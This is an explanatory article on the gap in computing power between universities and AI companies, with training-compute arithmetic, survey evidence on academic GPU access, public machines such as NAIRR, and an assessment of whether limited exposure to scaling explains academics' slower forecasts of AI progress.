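# The Compute Gap Between Universities and AI Companies, and Whether It Explains Academics' Forecasts

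## What is the claim about academics, compute and forecasts?

Systems such as ChatGPT run on AI models, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. A computer sets those numbers by processing very large amounts of data. For the most capable models, this takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, and AI companies have far more of it than universities. Stanford University's institute for AI puts the companies' advantage at over a thousandfold in a policy brief, *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) named this gap the compute divide in *The De-democratization of AI*.

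Academics also have a reputation for expecting less of AI than the companies do. In *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really coming*, Barfield (2025) reported for the news agency AFP that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were saying artificial general intelligence (AGI) was close, while many researchers saw this as marketing. AGI usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.

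Some people join these two observations. Academics underrate AI progress, they say, because academics see less of what happens when a model gets bigger. Spelled out, the argument has four links:

1. Universities lack the means to run experiments at the scale of the leading companies.
2. As a result, academics learn less about how models change with scale.
3. Academics forecast slower AI progress than industry researchers do.
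4. Knowing less about scale is what makes the academics' forecasts slower.

The argument needs all four links, and any one can fail even if the earlier ones hold. "Exposure" here means how much a researcher learns about the effects of scale, whether by running experiments, using models or hearing about unpublished work. The exposure explanation is the claim that academics forecast slower progress because they have less exposure.

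### Training, and how to count it

A model's parameters are its adjustable numbers. To train a language model, a program cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), feeds the model a stretch of them, and has it assign a probability to every possible next token. The program compares those probabilities with the token that came next to compute an error, called the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. A training run repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

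Pretraining is the first stage of training, which is usually general and uses very large amounts of data. Later stages use much smaller sets of examples to teach the model skills such as following instructions. Most of the work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as specialised chips, originally for computer graphics, that now handle the parallel calculations of AI. Pretraining can take far more GPU time than the later stages. In *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model that cost about €500,000 to train, pretraining took 235,000 of roughly 250,000 GPU-hours and the post-training stages took about 4,000.

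Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the rate at which a chip performs them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the two to a stock and a flow. EngGPT2 was trained on Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s, but the developers got only 21% of that in pretraining, or about 66 trillion. At that rate, 235,000 hours of chip time gives about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP for pretraining.

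That calculation starts from the hardware. There is another that needs only the size of the model and the amount of text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

*C* is training compute in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). When a model processes a token, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. Working back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP per parameter.

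The largest models in that paper had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the data set held about 23 billion tokens. Training such a model on the data once therefore takes 6 × (1.5 × 10⁹) × (2.3 × 10¹⁰), or about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A single A100 working at the EngGPT2 rate would need about 37 days. The full training of EngGPT2, which is not considered one of the largest models, took 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, about 275 times as much.

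The rule is approximate. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, a 2026 paper that uses the formula for all its models, warns that the true count varies with implementation details. *D* counts tokens processed, so a second pass through the same text doubles the compute. The formula covers a single run and excludes the trial runs and failures that came before it.

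### Why belief in scaling brings the date forward

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of their language models fell along smooth curves like this as they scaled up. Someone who expects the curve to continue, and useful abilities to improve along with it, can treat progress as something money buys. On this view, the date of human-level AI depends mostly on how fast companies add compute, and a forecast doesn't need to allow decades for a discovery nobody has made yet.

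People reasoned like this before they had the formulas. In 1997, TIME recounts, the computer scientist Hans Moravec argued that cheap hardware would match the computing power of the human brain in the 2020s. In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, recalls realising in 2019 that AGI might arrive much sooner than most people thought, after OpenAI's researchers discovered the scaling laws. This comes close to a small example of the exposure explanation. The paper by Kaplan and colleagues dates from 2020, so by his account Altman changed his mind because of results that outsiders could not yet read. He was speaking in retrospect, however, and has a stake in the subject.

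The best-known statement of the general idea is *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation are the most effective in the long run, by a large margin. His explanation of why researchers keep missing this is more relevant here than the conclusion. He wrote that most AI researchers have worked as if the available computation were constant, which would make building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available.

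A university group with a fixed budget has a practical reason to make that assumption. Its members would see clever ideas succeed but would rarely see what a thousand times more compute could have done instead. But Sutton was writing about AI researchers in general, and other people have inferred a difference between universities and companies from his essay.

### Where the argument can break

In *Why AI experts' jobs are always decades from being automated*, a 2023 guest post, Allen Hoskins bluntly argued that academics cannot predict the limits of deep learning while they work with toy models and older public ones, because AI companies build and test stronger systems months before releasing them. Kevin Roose of the New York Times made a milder version of the point in a column that the Oman Observer reprinted as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He wrote that the people building AI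 have the best information about its progress because they have access to more advanced systems than the public sees.

*Intuitions by ML researchers may get progressively worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to quantify the worry. The writer estimates that spending on the largest systems doubles about every 22 months, while spending per researcher doubles only every 80 to 90 months. At those rates, the gap between the largest models and the ones ordinary researchers train would double roughly every 30 months. The writer calls the calculation a sketch. Its inputs are rough (old figures for US government funding and a guess at how fast the field is growing), and it gives an average, although the post is about the median researcher.

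The post also raises the obvious objection that researchers can use models they did not train. A professor with no GPUs can try a company's new model once the company releases it, so a lack of compute does not necessarily mean a lack of exposure. The writer replies that many important intuitions come from training models oneself. That may well be right, but the post offers no evidence for it, and the inference from "cannot run the experiment" to "does not know the result" depends on a claim like this.

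Another difficulty with the causal link is that ignorance alone does not make a forecast later. A forecaster who knows less should be less certain and put more probability on both early and late dates. Low exposure would push academics towards forecasting slow progress only if the results they miss are better, on the whole, than they would have guessed.

Unpublished results at AI companies are sometimes disappointing. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote *Is AI progress slowing down?* after press reports in late 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into trouble with their next models. Industry leaders had switched from expressing confidence in bigger models to talking about other methods, and the three concluded that these leaders were "not significantly better informed than the rest of us". They thought vested interests influenced what the leaders said. They also argued that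 insiders have no advantage in expertise because academia has just as much, though a reader who quotes that passage on their site, AI Snake Oil, asks what the basis for it is. Even if they are right about expertise, academics may not have seen the companies' unpublished results.

No general stall followed the bad news of 2024. One current measure of AI progress is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that opened in April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, the research organisation METR added a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Any signs of trouble that insiders saw in late 2024 were a poor guide to the next eighteen months.

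Finally, even if the first three links hold, something else could explain academics' forecasts. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI programme at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to go and work for the companies. In that case, their optimism would lead to their access to compute, rather than result from it. Hoskins himself argues that academics are biased in general, and lack of access is one of several reasons he gives. He also says that universities reward novelty over engineering, that researchers have careers invested in rival methods, and that senior researchers remember the years when neural networks barely worked.

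### Who is an academic and who is an insider

The exposure explanation has to distinguish between groups within industry that the phrase "academia against industry" treats as one. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date. Many industry researchers work elsewhere, on problems that don't need a giant cluster. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that some industry teams have computing resources similar to those of academics. Access also varies within companies, and some employees report having little more compute than academics have, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

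Universities differ among themselves just as much. Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to see what changed after 2012, when deep learning on GPUs took off. They estimated that the 50 top-ranked universities published 40 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they otherwise would have, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Firms also collaborated mainly with elite universities, so the original "compute divide" was between large technology firms and non-elite universities, with places like Stanford or MIT on neither side. Some people also belong to two groups at once. Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling paper, listed both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI as affiliations.

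*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats company leaders separately from AI researchers in general. It says the leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but discounts their forecasts because they are selected for optimism and want to raise money. A comparison between Altman and the average professor therefore mixes differences in information, optimism and financial incentives.

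Keeping the groups apart makes it possible to test the exposure explanation. If exposure drives forecasts, the large gap should be between people who see frontier results and everyone else, and industry researchers without such access should forecast much as academics do. Career choice would also make frontier staff more optimistic than other people, but it gives no obvious reason for colleagues at the same company to differ by level of access.

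### What academics may be sceptical about

The word "sceptic" also has several meanings. A sceptic may simply be someone who gives later dates for human-level AI. The best-known surveys ask when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports one such survey, says that researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them in a good position to make educated guesses, but cautions that their expertise is in AI research.

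Doubting that scaling is enough is a separate opinion. Barfield reports that more than three quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI, and he takes this as a sign of what most academics believe. But the statement has no date in it. A respondent could agree with it and still expect AGI within ten years, by way of some new idea. The doubt is not peculiar to universities either. Yann LeCun voiced it as chief AI scientist of Meta, and TIME's *Is AI progress slowing down* reported that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and an ardent believer in scaling, had come to think that the gains from bigger models had levelled off. (TIME added that Sutskever's new company had less compute than its rivals and stood to benefit if he was right.)

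Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt is among those who see less danger. He told Barfield that machines will take a long time to match human intelligence, if they ever do, and that he worries far more about present harms such as discrimination. Kersting combines late dates with low alarm, but a person can also expect powerful AI soon and think it manageable, or expect it late and dread it. Surveys on risk often include a different kind of question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covers 111 AI professionals, about two thirds of them academics, and one of its questions is when they would like AGI to be built, which is a preference and doesn't show when they expect it.

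The exposure explanation applies most directly to academics' doubt about scaling, and to their forecast dates through that doubt. It leads to no clear prediction about their views on risk, because a researcher who saw more of the companies' results might find the models more capable than she had thought, and either easier or harder to control.

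## How much less computing power do universities have?

Estimates of the gap range from a factor of five to a factor of over a thousand, the latter from Stanford's policy brief. Both can be right because they depend on who is being compared. The lower figure describes the hardware used for ordinary research papers, where company researchers often use hardware similar to what professors use. The gap is far wider when the comparison is with the few machines that train frontier models.

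### The hardware behind published papers

The fivefold figure comes from Besiroglu and colleagues, who examined the hardware reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine-learning conference. On average, teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams' hardware. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best academic set-up. It is unclear how many papers these figures are based on, because the chart's caption gives 2,333 while the methods section describes a random sample of 519. The researchers could work out the training compute for only 109 models.

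An average over papers understates the gap at the frontier, mainly because the sample includes few frontier training runs. Companies choose what to publish, and one that spends months training its next product has little reason to describe the run in a conference paper. Many of the industry papers in the sample come from people testing an idea on a few chips. The industry group also includes professors who wrote a paper with a company co-author. Finally, the comparison uses peak speed, so it leaves out how long each team ran its chips.

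Besiroglu and colleagues also found a much bigger gap between the largest single models. The largest self-supervised model (one that learns by predicting parts of its own training data) from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which works on proteins. The team trained it on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model. The gap was therefore more than a hundredfold for the largest models, compared with fivefold on average.

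*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers from eight conferences between 2022 and 2024, all about foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. As in the earlier count, GPU use was skewed. The median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, so a few papers must have used far more than the rest. The study found no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether the senior author worked at a university or a company. But when it counted the speed of the chips as well as their number, industry dominated the top of the range.

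These numbers are based on incomplete reporting. Only about one in six papers gave a GPU count, and the language model the researchers used to extract the counts missed many of them. The researchers also surveyed 229 first authors, and for 140 papers they could compare the published count with the author's own. In 65 of those cases, the author had used more GPUs than the paper stated, apparently for experiments left out of the paper.

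Hao and colleagues found that the number of GPUs per project changed little over time, even as many academics moved into foundation models. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs in each year covered, while foundation models rose from 2% of accepted papers to 35%. Nearly half of the papers were about running existing models, and only 13% dealt with pretraining.

### What an academic group can train

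*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions, most of them PhD students, in April 2024 about the computing power they had. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10% had any access to H100s, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

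Two thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One reported waiting up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits got much longer around deadlines. For 41%, the cluster could not run a job across more than one machine, which limits the size of model researchers can train regardless of how much time they have. One professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four gaming-class GPUs.

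Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed only fifty people, whom they recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so researchers who were unhappy with their hardware may have been more likely to respond. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a November 2026 article for the Computing Community Consortium, still describes academic compute using a 2024 survey with the same results, which suggests that nobody has done a much better survey since.

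Khandelwal and colleagues then measured how far such hardware goes. For each pairing of a model with a set of GPUs, they searched for the fastest settings, timed a few training steps and multiplied up to the length of the original run. Their results for Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published enough detail for others to repeat the training, come out as follows in days:

| Model size (parameters) | One RTX 3090 (gaming class) | Four A100s | Eight A100s | Eight H100s |
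|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 41 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 billion | 370 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 1,515 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | impossible | 170 | 77 | 32 |

The paper presents this as more encouraging than academics expect, with some justification. The one-billion-parameter model originally took 64 GPUs three days to train, and the paper's settings need about a third of that GPU time. A machine with four A100s cost about $85,000 at the time, which a good grant could cover.

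But 18 days on that machine is only enough for one run of one model, and studying scaling takes a series of runs at different sizes. The timings also assume that the researcher already knows the right settings and that nothing breaks. Only 17% of the respondents ran pretraining experiments on models under a billion parameters, while most used their GPUs to adapt or run existing models and to train small ones.

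### How long a frontier run would take

The largest job in that table occupies eight H100s for a month. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 has a peak rate of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the arithmetic that AI training uses. Suppose that the researchers get 40% of the peak, which is nearly double what the EngGPT2 developers got from their older chips. Eight H100s then deliver 8 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵, or 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the training time is

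$$\frac{2\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}}{3.2\times10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}} \approx 6.3\times10^{9}\ \text{s} \approx 200\ \text{years}$$

Outside estimates for the largest runs of 2025 reach about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times as much and would take the same eight chips about 5,000 years.

Some universities have far more than eight GPUs. Princeton bought a cluster of 300 H100s for research on generative AI, according to a paper by the data-centre company NEXTDC. Training GPT-4 on that cluster would take about 5 years, and the larger run would take about 130.

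For the other end of the scale there is State of AI's *Compute Index*, which lists clusters built from H100s and their close relatives, the generation of chips that Nvidia calls Hopper. In mid-2026 the largest was Colossus 1, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI and has 200,000 of them. Tesla had about 66,000 and Meta 49,152 in two clusters. The index also includes large public machines, among them JUPITER in Germany, with 23,536, and Alps in Switzerland, with 10,752. The same sum, with every chip treated as an H100, gives these times:

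| Machine | Chips | GPT-4 (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One academic server | 8 | 200 years | 5,000 years |
| Princeton's cluster | 300 | 5 years | 130 years |
| Alps (public) | 10,752 | 54 days | 3.7 years |
| JUPITER (public) | 23,536 | 25 days | 20 months |
| Colossus 1 (company) | 200,000 | 3 days | 72 days |

The table makes the small machines look more capable than they are, partly because it ignores memory. A model has to fit on the chips before anyone can train it, and Khandelwal and colleagues could not train even the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on a single GPU of any kind. The compute used to train notable models is also growing, with a doubling time that Allen and Taufer put at roughly five months. If that pace held for the five years that Princeton's cluster needed to reproduce GPT-4, compute at the frontier would double twelve times, or grow about 4,000-fold.

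The table overstates the gap in one respect, because a company also needs chips to serve its customers and run smaller experiments and cannot use its largest cluster for a single run all year. But the list covers only Hopper chips, and companies also have newer generations. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 460,904 installed Hopper GPUs across the clusters it tracks, so Colossus 1 alone accounts for over 40% of them.

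Universities cannot afford computing on that scale. The University of Texas at Austin has one of the largest academic collections of GPUs. In *UT Eclipses 5,000 GPUs To Increase Dominance in Open-Source AI* (2025), the university promises its generative AI researchers more than 1,000 advanced GPUs, a level of access it calls unrivalled in academia. Training GPT-4 on 1,000 GPUs as fast as H100s would still take about 19 months.

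Most departments fall far short of this. Allen and Taufer report that a US computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on research in the latest year of an annual survey, up from $28.5 million the year before. Spending at the 25th percentile barely changed. Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2024. At that price, even the 90th-percentile department could buy about 1,500 chips if it spent all of that money on them, leaving nothing for salaries or electricity.

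### What researchers say holds them back

The compute gap would matter less if academics did not want to train large models. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States, about two thirds of them academics, and found that compute was not their main complaint. Asked about their most significant project of the previous five years, 90% rated talent, skills or specialised knowledge as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. With double the budget, about half would first have hired people, and only about a fifth would have bought compute.

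They also rejected or abandoned projects for lack of data or researchers more often than for lack of compute. Academics spent less on compute for their most demanding project, but the GPU-hours they reported did not differ significantly from those in industry.

That last result is weak evidence against the compute divide because GPU-hours are a poor measure of computing power. An hour on a gaming card counts the same as an hour on a data-centre chip, although Khandelwal and colleagues list the gaming card at 70 trillion FLOP/s and the data-centre chip at 310 trillion. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may be using slower GPUs. They prefer GPU-hours to cost because more respondents could supply them, and because a professor who uses a cluster the university has already paid for may report spending nothing.

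Nearly all the answers came in by July 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and a survey today might well get different answers. Most of the industry respondents worked for large companies, but not necessarily on the teams that train frontier models.

A more basic difficulty is that researchers choose projects to fit the compute they have. One respondent wrote of "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things" and added that there were several lifetimes' worth of such projects. In the past two years, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute. Someone who always chooses projects that fit would be in that group and could truthfully say that compute is not the problem. But they would also never run a large experiment, which is what matters for the exposure explanation.

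The common view that academics lack compute fits heavy users better. People who used more compute worried more about having enough, and the academics who used the most were the most worried. Academics were also more likely than industry researchers to report that their compute needs had grown faster than their access.

Gelles and colleagues also asked what drives progress in AI. Of all respondents, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, and 40% that it would drive the next decade's. For better algorithms, the share rose from 31% to 53%. Heavy users of compute were more likely to credit it for both periods. The exposure explanation predicts this pattern, but it would fit just as well if people who believe in compute seek out projects that need it. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers do select themselves into compute-heavy work.

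The survey shows that most AI researchers, in companies as well as universities, are not trying to train very large models and are more concerned about other shortages than about computing power. Common accounts of the compute shortage are therefore exaggerated. But the survey was not designed to measure the gap between a university group and a frontier developer, so it is not evidence that this gap is smaller.

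### Public machines

Governments have tried to fill the gap with shared computing. In the United States the main effort is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, which began as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers and teachers time on machines that belong to universities, government laboratories and companies.

*The NAIRR Pilot Estimating Compute*, from CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Gelles and colleagues work, puts the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 5,000 H100s. That total came from about 29,000 GPUs, so the average one was much slower than an H100. Many of the machines also served other sciences and were available for AI for only part of the year. After allowing for this, CSET estimated that the pilot had about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to allocate in total. That is a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, and no single project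 could have all of it.

The pilot later grew. Five of the machines listed in Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) have a total of 1,360 H100-class chips. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, says the cloud company Voltage Park also donated a million H100-hours. At 40% of peak performance, that is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to increase CSET's total by nearly half. The State of AI index lists Voltage Park as having 24,000 H100s, which could supply a million hours in under two days.

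The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), and NSF is now making it permanent. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a $35 million award over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with its counterpart in Texas. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the new center will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single portal and support users, and that the pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators. The award does not cover buying infrastructure, according to *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, GrantExec's summary of NSF's call for proposals, so it may give more academics access but won't give them larger machines.

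Access to national machines has so far gone mostly to universities that were already strong. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive in the American classification, took about three quarters of the computing time on national resources between 2014 and 2023. The NSF award that funds ACCESS, the programme through which many researchers apply for this time, ends in 2027.

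Individual states have made less progress. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, set up a consortium to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. The consortium's report is due by January 2027, so there is no machine to compare yet. Texas is further along because it hosts national facilities. UT Austin expects its new supercomputer, Horizon, to be ten times as powerful as Frontera, which it called the leading academic supercomputer in 2025.

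India instead subsidised time on GPUs, most of them owned by private providers. The scheme had about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, more than any public machine in the table, but academics share them with start-ups and other users. Ram Kumar Kakani, vice-chancellor of RV University in Bengaluru, told the newspaper Mint that academia's share had been "very small", and suggested that research grants include a fixed number of GPU-hours.

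Mint reported in November 2026 that the Manipal Institute of Technology's Bengaluru campus has eight GPUs for all its students and researchers, and that Cochin University of Science and Technology charges outside academics to use its 24 A100s. IIT Kanpur, one of India's elite engineering schools, plans a facility costing two billion rupees. At the prices Mint quotes, that would buy between 400 and 800 H100s if the institute spent all of it on chips.

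Europe has come closest to closing the gap. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) puts even the most powerful university-owned clusters in the United States at roughly 0.1 to 10 petaflops, where a petaflop is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists Alps, a large public machine, at 434.9 petaflops. These ratings are based on a slower, more precise kind of arithmetic than AI training uses, so they cannot be used in the calculations above. The United Kingdom's Isambard-AI, which opened fully at the University of Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips of the same class as those in Alps, about half as many. Researchers there could train GPT-4 in three and a half months if they had the whole machine to themselves.

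University researchers would not normally get the whole machine. A Swiss respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues to expect the chips in Alps to serve all the country's universities. Giving one team all of it for 54 uninterrupted days would shut out everyone else. Public funders can still give a single project a large share, as the Swiss did for Apertus, an open language model trained on Alps. But on these figures, even JUPITER, the largest public machine in the table, would need 25 days of exclusive use to reproduce a frontier training run from early 2023, and 20 months to complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The larger run would occupy Alps until the middle of 2030.

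## Has industry taken over research on large models, and is compute the reason?

Companies now build nearly all of the largest AI models. Their share of the ten biggest, averaged over three years, rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Universities' share of AI research as a whole has fallen much less, and most papers still have a university author. It is hard to tell how much of the companies' lead in large models is due to compute, the obvious explanation, because companies were also hiring researchers away from universities, paying them far more, and employing engineers to run big clusters.

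### Who builds the large models

The 96% figure ranks models by their number of parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues instead ranked notable models by training compute and looked at the top quarter for each period. Academic labs built about 65% of this group in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams were building around 81%. Joint teams from industry and academia have built about a fifth since 2012.

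They also counted models with more than a billion parameters. Of the 23 released in 2022, 16 came from companies alone, one came from academia alone, and the other six came from joint teams or other organisations. A fixed threshold like this goes out of date quickly. Eight H100s can train a billion-parameter model in about four days, so the same count today could include many modest university projects, and we would learn little about the frontier from it.

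Parameter count is also an imperfect measure of compute, because a company can use more compute to train on more text without making the model bigger. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years while estimated training compute has kept rising. But some leading companies have stopped publishing their models' sizes, so the true counts may have grown too.

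Epoch AI, a research institute, selects its list of notable models by hand, using criteria such as a record result, historical importance or many citations. Record results often take a lot of compute, so the list probably leans towards models that used a lot of it. A small model that a university group trains to answer a scientific question may never appear. Besiroglu and colleagues removed one source of bias by leaving out models that qualified only through wide use or deployment, a criterion that favours companies because they have the customers.

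Stanford HAI's latest count, based on Epoch's list as of February 2026, covers 95 notable models released in 2025. Of these, 87 came from industry, one from academia, five from joint teams and two from elsewhere. According to an earlier Stanford HAI policy brief, industry produced 51 and academia 15 in 2023, and academia had produced the most until 2014. These counts include notable models of every size, so they do not continue the series for the top quarter by compute.

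The drop from 15 to one may be partly due to timing. A company's model can qualify on the day it breaks a record, but a university model that qualifies through citations has to wait for them. Epoch keeps adding older models to the list, so some academic models from 2025 will probably join it later, but far too few to change the overall trend.

Universities also contributed to joint models, so counting only the single academic model understates their role. Tsinghua University in Beijing contributed to four of the notable models of 2025, as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the University of Illinois contributed to three.

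### AI research as a whole

Companies do not dominate AI publishing in the same way. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) examined 14,686 papers from five leading conferences between 2010 and 2019. Papers by industry researchers alone never exceeded 6% of a year's total, while papers by industry and academic researchers together rose from 15% to 37%. Over the decade, about 96% of papers had at least one academic author, although "academic" here includes government and non-profit laboratories.

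Industry's influence grew more than its share of papers. Kotseruba and colleagues identified the 100 authors most central to the field's co-authorship network in each year. The proportion with an industry affiliation rose from 20% in 2010 to nearly 60% in 2019.

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on individual researchers. It links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to Census Bureau records of their jobs and earnings. Industry employed 48% of these researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, but its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The study counts every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals, which helps explain why its share of researchers was already so high in 2001.

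Industry has taken over building the largest AI models, but not writing papers. Paper counts understate how much AI research happens in companies, because company researchers publish less, while counts of large models leave out most of what AI researchers do.

### What changed after 2012

Ahmed and Wahed tried to establish a cause. In 2012 AlexNet, a model trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image recognition contest by a margin that surprised most of the field, and deep learning spread quickly afterwards. They estimated how many papers each kind of organisation would have published at AI conferences if this had not happened, using the generalized synthetic control method with conferences in other parts of computer science as a comparison.

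Their data cover 10 AI conferences and 47 others, on subjects such as mobile computing and algorithms, from 2000 to 2019. For each conference and year, they counted the papers with at least one author from a given group, such as the 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500. The model for a world without the breakthrough is

$$Y_{it}(0) = \beta x_{it} + \lambda_i' f_t + \alpha_i + \eta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

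Here $Y_{it}(0)$ is the group's number of papers at conference *i* in year *t*, and $x_{it}$ is the total number of papers at that conference. The term $\alpha_i$ is the conference's usual level, $\eta_t$ is a shift that affects every conference equally in that year, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is random error. The remaining term does most of the work. The factors $f_t$ are trends that affect all the conferences but not to the same degree, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly conference *i* responds to each of them. The calculation then goes as follows:

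1. Estimate the shared trends from the 47 non-AI conferences over all 20 years. The number of trends is whatever best predicts data held back from the estimate.
2. Use the AI conferences' figures from before 2012 to estimate how strongly each one responds to those trends.
3. Put the two together to predict each AI conference's figures from 2012 onwards.
4. Subtract the predictions from the real figures and average the differences.

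Suppose that, up to 2011, a shared trend had affected company papers at one AI conference twice as strongly as average. The prediction assumes this would have continued, and anything beyond that counts as the effect of deep learning.

Ahmed and Wahed ran this in two ways. They first gave every group full credit for a paper on which it had an author, then divided the credit among the authors and their affiliations. The differences, in papers per AI conference per year, were:

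| Group | Full credit | Divided credit |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

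The gain for large technology companies was small until about 2014 and reached around 180 papers per conference by 2019. Large companies outside technology had no measurable gain. Much of the growth came from papers that companies wrote with universities, which rose by about 41 per conference, including 26 with a university in the top 50. Papers by companies alone rose by about 8 per conference.

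The model adjusts for the size of each conference, and the AI conferences grew a great deal. A figure of −14 therefore means fewer papers than expected at a conference that large, not necessarily fewer than before. Because credit is divided among groups at a conference of a given size, a gain for one group also means a smaller share for others. Lower-ranked universities could have lost share simply because other groups expanded faster.

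### What the method has to assume

The estimate assumes that the 2012 breakthrough was a surprise. If companies had seen it coming and moved into AI earlier, the pre-2012 figures would already include part of the effect. Most accounts from the time support Ahmed and Wahed's view that it was a surprise.

The comparison also assumes that the non-AI conferences were unaffected, which is harder to accept. A company that moved its researchers into AI might have published less on other subjects. The comparison conferences would then understate what the company would otherwise have done, making the estimated effect too large. Ahmed and Wahed acknowledge that their later estimates for companies may be too high for this reason.

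The method also assumes that the AI conferences would have kept the same relationship to the shared trends, and that nothing else affected only those conferences after 2012. Ahmed and Wahed tested the method by treating software engineering conferences as if deep learning had transformed them, and separately by moving the date of the breakthrough back to 2009. They found no effect in either test. These checks make it less likely that the result is a statistical accident.

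The synthetic control estimates do not show that compute was the cause, because they measure the overall effect of deep learning's arrival. That arrival simultaneously raised the value of fast chips, large datasets and the few people who knew how to get neural networks to work. Large technology companies had an advantage in all three, and the method cannot separate their effects.

### The evidence on compute itself

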